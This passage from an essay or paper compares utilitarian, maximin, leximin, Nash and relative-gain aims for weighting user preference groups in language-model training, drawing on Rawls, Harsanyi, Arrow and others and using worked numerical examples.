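In training too, the resources needed to satisfy a preference often depend on circumstances. Swahili speakers, for example, did not choose their first language or how little Swahili text Conneau and colleagues had for training. On Cohen's view, they would have a strong claim to extra training, while users who have decided that they want every answer in rhyme would have a weak one.

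Developers can't tell from a group's rewards whether its members chose their preferences, and the answer may be unclear even with much more information. Cohen gives the example of grumpy people, who need more than others to become cheerful and whom we might pity or blame. He also accepts an argument from the philosopher John Rawls that pleasure in discriminating against others should not count at all. This would rule out claims based on some of the requests a developer's rules forbid.

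A group can be owed compensation without being owed more training. Cohen would let society compensate people for a disadvantage instead of removing it if removing it would cost more. If giving a group extra weight in training barely improves the answers it receives, the developer might help the group's members more by paying for their access to a specialized model or a human expert.

### Absolute priority for the worst-off

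In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society without knowing their own position in it. He argues that they would allow social and economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off, which leads to a maximin rule. The economist Amartya Sen had proposed leximin in 1970 to deal with ties, and Rawls uses the same rule when he needs a more precise principle.

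Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, uses a similar thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. He argues that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the society with the highest average welfare. Maximin would be rational only for someone almost certain to be the worst-off person, which he sees no reason to assume.

His main counterexample has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. With the drug, the first patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the second, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Under maximin, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while a utilitarian would give it to the otherwise healthy patient, who would benefit more.

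Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replies that his case for maximin as a principle of fairness doesn't depend on using it as a rule for choices under uncertainty. This answers Harsanyi's argument about probabilities but not the antibiotic example. He answers that example by restricting maximin to the basic institutions of society, which excludes a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi responds that scale makes no difference, because a national health service also has to choose between the patients who would benefit most and the most hopelessly ill, and its choice affects hundreds of thousands of people.

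Harsanyi is right that the doctor example remains a problem for maximin when large numbers of people are involved. But Rawls's restriction of maximin to a society's institutions still matters for training, because a developer who sets task weights is dividing a scarce resource, much as the doctor is. Rawls's theory therefore gives little direct support to maximin training, even if maximin is the right principle for those institutions.

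Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, worries that the worst-off could make unlimited claims. Maximin would seem to require medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if their cost reduced everyone else to poverty. Arrow also describes a person who can't get much pleasure from anything. That person may be the worst-off and therefore determine how society distributes income, despite gaining little from it. A group whose preferences can't be satisfied could have the same influence on maximin training.

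Rawls argues that such cases won't arise in practice, because in a just society gains for the better-off also help the worst-off. Arrow finds this implausible, since a government can easily cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. He adds that if everyone's welfare did rise together, maximin and the utilitarian sum would lead to the same policies. Groups sometimes do gain together in training, as the seven languages did in Conneau and colleagues' joint model, but the choice of aim matters when helping one group harms another.

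A stronger reply is that Rawls compares people's positions by their shares of primary goods, not by their satisfaction. Primary goods are things people need whatever their plans, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Arrow objects that a person who is happy with water and soy flour would then count as no better off than someone with the same income who is desperate without claret and plovers' eggs. Rawls accepts this result in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He argues that people can adjust their tastes to the income they expect, and that those with modest tastes shouldn't have to pay for other people's lack of foresight. But he sets aside special medical needs, such as Arrow's example of a person with haemophilia who needs treatment costing $4,000 a year.

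By Rawls's own measure, then, a dissatisfied preference group is not necessarily the worst-off. If the groups had equal shares of the training resources, a group with expensive tastes would have no special priority. MaxMin-RLHF instead compares rewards, which is closer to the version of Rawls's principle that Sen and Williams note economists commonly use. That version considers only the welfare of the worst-off person.

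### Three policies for three groups

Suppose that students, office workers and specialists are equally large groups of users, and that we can measure their welfare on a common scale from 0 to 1. The specialists want highly technical answers that the model can rarely give. The developer has to choose among three policies:

| | Achievable optimum | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
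| Students | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Office workers | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Specialists | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | **1.90** | 1.52 | 1.89 |
| Product | | **0.144** | 0.092 | 0.143 |
| Lowest welfare | | 0.20 | **0.22** | 0.20 |
| Largest shortfall from the optimum | | **0.05** | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Policy 1 is best under the utilitarian and Nash aims, and under a rule that minimizes the largest shortfall. Maximin and leximin favor policy 2, which raises the specialists' welfare by 0.02 compared with policy 1 but lowers every other group's by 0.20. Policy 2 would be best under the utilitarian aim only if a gain for specialists counted more than 20 times as much as an equal gain for anyone else.

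In Harsanyi's thought experiment, a person with an equal chance of belonging to each group expects a welfare of 0.63 under policy 1 and 0.51 under policy 2. Choosing policy 2 would make sense for someone who was sure to be a specialist.

If policy 2 were not available, maximin would rank the other two policies equally, because the specialists get 0.20 under both. Leximin would rank policy 3 higher, since the second-lowest welfare is 0.83 there and 0.80 under policy 1. The students would lose 0.04, slightly more than the office workers would gain. Breaking ties this way can cause much larger losses. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* gives an example in which leximin ranks welfare levels of 6, 6 and 2 above levels of 55, 5 and 2, even though one person loses 49 so that another can gain 1.

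Leximin therefore treats a group that cannot improve at all very differently from one that can improve slightly. If the specialists' welfare were 0.20 under every policy, they would not affect the choice of policy. Because policy 2 can raise it to 0.22, leximin favors that policy despite a combined loss of 0.40 for the other groups. That small gain might not be real. If welfare is the share of satisfied users, and the developer tests each policy on a separate sample of 1,000 specialists, the standard error of the difference is about 0.018, so random variation could easily produce a difference of 0.02.

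Arrow shows that there are positions between the sum and maximin. He replaces each welfare level u with −u^(−a), where a is positive, and adds the results. This is the same family of aims that FairGrad uses, with α = a + 1, so the ranking approaches maximin as a grows. In the example, policy 1 still ranks above policy 2 at a = 1, with totals of −7.36 and −7.64. At a = 2, the totals are −27.8 and −25.5, so policy 2 ranks higher.

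For Arrow, this makes maximin a limiting case of utilitarianism for people who are extremely averse to risk. Harsanyi's measure of welfare comes from the gambles people would accept, so it already includes their attitudes to risk, whereas a satisfaction score doesn't. If a score of 0.20 means a model is almost useless to someone, while 0.70 and 0.90 are both good enough, even a utilitarian should rescale the scores before adding them.

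The shortfall rule depends heavily on the estimated optima. Suppose the developer estimated the specialists' optimum from a separate model that had too little data, and the true figure is 0.80. The largest shortfalls are then 0.60, 0.58 and 0.60, so the rule now selects policy 2. The choices under the other aims stay the same because those aims don't use the optima.

Switching to policy 2 would be a poor response to this discovery, because it raises specialists only to 0.22, when they could reach 0.80, and still makes everyone else much worse off. A group's shortfall measures how much it could gain under some policy, which may be more than it would gain under the available ones. The corrected estimate gives the developer a good reason to collect more specialist data or try a different training method, but much less reason to adopt policy 2.

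### What each aim has to compare

The example assumes that a welfare of 0.20 means the same thing for every group. Fitted reward models don't guarantee this, and the utilitarian and leximin aims depend on it to different degrees. Sen began to classify these requirements for comparing welfare in 1970.

A sum requires common units, so that we can tell whether one group's gain is larger than another's loss. It doesn't require a common zero, because adding 5 to all of one group's scores raises the sum by 5 under every policy. Leximin requires common levels, so that we can tell which group is worse off. Arrow points out that maximin is less demanding in this respect, because it uses only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. This is also true of leximin, so squaring every score in the example would not change its ranking.

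In 1977, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that the ways we can compare different people's welfare largely determine the rule for ranking options. They considered rules that treat everyone alike, rank an option higher if it makes everyone better off, and rank two options using only people's welfare under those options. If we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, the only such rule is to rank options by the sum of everyone's welfare.

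Compare a policy that gives two groups scores of 3 and 1 with a policy that gives them 2 and 2. If score levels carry no information, subtracting 2 from all of the first group's scores and 1 from all of the second's must leave the ranking of the policies unchanged. The policies now give (1, 0) and (0, 1), which differ only in which group gets the 1, so a rule that treats the groups alike must rank them equally. It must therefore also rank (3, 1) and (2, 2) equally, as ranking by total score does.

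D'Aspremont and Gevers found that only two rules remain if welfare levels can be compared across people but units cannot, and if people whose welfare is the same under both options do not affect the ranking. One is leximin. The other is its opposite, which gives absolute priority to the best-off and is ruled out by even a weak fairness requirement.

Peter Hammond derived leximin in 1976 from a condition on choices that affect only two groups, one of which is worse off than the other under both options. The condition favours the option that is better for the worse-off group, however much the other group loses. Two such choices lead from policy 1 to policy 2. The first lowers the office workers from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises the specialists from 0.20 to 0.21. The second lowers the students from 0.90 to 0.70 and raises the specialists from 0.21 to 0.22. Anyone who finds policy 2 unreasonable has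 to reject at least one of these steps.

These requirements determine which kinds of normalization are harmless. Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation changes the unit in which that group's welfare is measured, so it can change which policy a utilitarian aim favours. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 for the students and office workers but only 0.01 for the specialists, because nearly all the answers they receive are equally poor. If we divide each group's welfare by its standard deviation and add the results, policy 1 scores 26.8 and policy 2 scores 27.2. Policy 2 now comes out ahead because the division makes the specialists' gain of 0.02 count as much as a gain of 0.50 for another group.

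Subtracting a baseline from a group's rewards changes its level, so it can change a leximin result. Suppose the starting model gives the three groups 0.75, 0.50 and 0.10, and the developer subtracts these figures to measure progress:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| Office workers | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Specialists | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
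| Sum | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The students are now the lowest group under policy 2, and the leximin choice changes to policy 1. The sums have all fallen by 1.35, so their order is the same.

Personalized GRPO subtracts a group's mean reward from each of its rewards and divides by the group's standard deviation. Its objective is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, so the subtraction doesn't affect which policy is best, but the division does. In MaxMin-RLHF, either operation could change which group counts as worst off. Minimizing the largest shortfall from a group's optimum requires the groups' rewards to share a unit but not a zero point, because adding a constant to a group's rewards raises its optimum by the same amount and leaves the shortfall unchanged.

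Normalization isn't necessarily a mistake, because if each group's reward model has its own arbitrary unit, the raw sum has no clear meaning either. But dividing each group's reward by its standard deviation gives a utilitarian result only if one standard deviation matters equally to every group, so a developer who does this is making a judgment about how welfare compares across groups. Harsanyi compares welfare by imagining being in another person's position with that person's tastes. He admits that such judgments are often mistaken, but thinks that people can't avoid making them.

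### Equal training, equal welfare and the greatest gain

Equal learning signals give each group an equal share of an input, much as dividing the wealthy man's estate equally would give his children equal inheritances but not equally satisfying lives. In the three-policy example, equal signals might well produce something like policy 1, where the students' welfare is more than four times the specialists'.

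Equal welfare would be a much worse target. The specialists can't rise above 0.25, so the developer could reach it only by making the other groups worse off, as with equal losses. None of the aims in the example would justify this. Even under leximin, the other groups would have as much welfare as they can without making the specialists worse off.

The utilitarian aim doesn't require equal signals either, because a utilitarian developer trains for whichever group gains most from the extra effort. This can be a group with very low rewards, so the aim doesn't always favour groups that are easy to satisfy. In Harsanyi's example, the otherwise healthy patient gets the antibiotic because it saves that patient's life. If that patient would recover without it, a utilitarian would give it to the patient with cancer.

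Suppose the developer can afford three more blocks of training, each of which helps one group. The specialists' optimum is 0.80, and successive blocks would raise their welfare by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.005. The office workers would gain 0.02 from their first block and the students 0.01 from theirs. These are the results of three ways to divide the training:

| Aim | Blocks for specialists | Blocks for office workers | Blocks for students | Total gain |
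|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Leximin | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.155 |
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.130 |

The utilitarian gives the specialists twice their equal share while they are learning quickly, then stops when another group would gain more. Under leximin, the specialists keep receiving more as long as they gain anything from it. If their first block would have raised their welfare by only 0.005, the utilitarian would have given them nothing.

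Training on the plain sum of the groups' welfare automatically tends to favor the groups that are easiest to help, because a group's gradient is large when a small change in the parameters would help it a lot and zero when no small change would help. Rules that make all the gradients equally large remove this information.

The current gradient can still poorly predict how much a group could gain in the long run. If the model has never given a group a successful answer, GRPO produces no update for that group, even if a few demonstrations would start progress. A utilitarian should compare the total gains achievable with the training budget, including gains from methods other than the current one.

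### Relative gains as a middle position

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different way to divide benefits in 1975, as a solution to bargaining problems. Let dᵢ be what party i would get without an agreement, and let mᵢ be the most it could get from an agreement that leaves nobody worse off than without one. Party i's relative gain from a result uᵢ is

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

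When two parties can agree on any mixture of the available results, the solution makes their relative gains equal and as large as possible. A fixed list of policies may not include one that gives equal relative gains. A developer could instead choose the policy whose lowest relative gain is highest, and break ties by comparing the second-lowest gains.

Suppose the starting model gives the students, office workers and specialists 0.50, 0.40 and 0.15, and use the original achievable optima for mᵢ. The relative gains are:

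| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 89% | 44% | 80% |
| Office workers | 89% | 44% | 96% |
| Specialists | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Policies 1 and 3 tie on the lowest figure, at 50%, and policy 1 does better on the second-lowest. This standard entitles the specialists to a similar proportion of their possible gains, but not to the same level of welfare as the other groups. It protects them more than the utilitarian sum, which would sacrifice all of their gains for a slightly larger total gain to the other groups. Unlike leximin, it doesn't keep favouring them just because their ceiling is low.

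Relative gains can also be compared without a common unit or zero point, which is a practical advantage with fitted reward models. If the specialists' reward model multiplied all its scores by 100 and added 7, their starting and optimal scores would change in the same way, so their percentage gains would stay the same.

The method assumes instead that moving from the starting point to the optimum matters equally to every group. Harsanyi and Rawls both reject a similar way of comparing welfare, which assigns everyone the same highest and lowest possible levels. They agree that using it in ethics would require arbitrary moral assumptions.

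This assumption is most harmful when a group has almost nothing to gain. If the specialists had started at 0.19, their range would be only 0.06. Their relative gain would be 17% under policy 1 and 50% under policy 2, and the rule would switch to policy 2. Dividing by a tiny range magnifies small differences, just as dividing by a tiny standard deviation does. Maximizing the Nash product of the gains would still select policy 1, because it doesn't involve dividing by the range. If a group's starting point is already its optimum, its relative gain is 0/0, and the developer has to leave that group out of the calculation.

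Relative gains and shortfalls both depend on what counts as a group's best possible result. Dworkin's example of Jack and Jill, who have similar lives and equal resources, shows how this can go wrong. Jack believes that with unlimited resources he could explain the origin of the universe, so he thinks his life is only a small fraction as good as it could be. Jill has no such dream and thinks her life is close to its best. Jack has the larger shortfall, but Dworkin sees no reason to transfer resources from Jill to him. In training, the benchmark should likewise be a result a model could actually achieve, not the perfect answers a group can imagine.

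Dworkin also argues that people can't reasonably regret missing the life they would have had with an unfairly large share of the world's resources. A group's achievable optimum relies on such a share if it comes from a full-size model that serves that group alone, since the developer may not be able to afford one for every group. Standley and colleagues' comparison with smaller networks suggests that a model built with the group's fair share of the computation would be a better benchmark.
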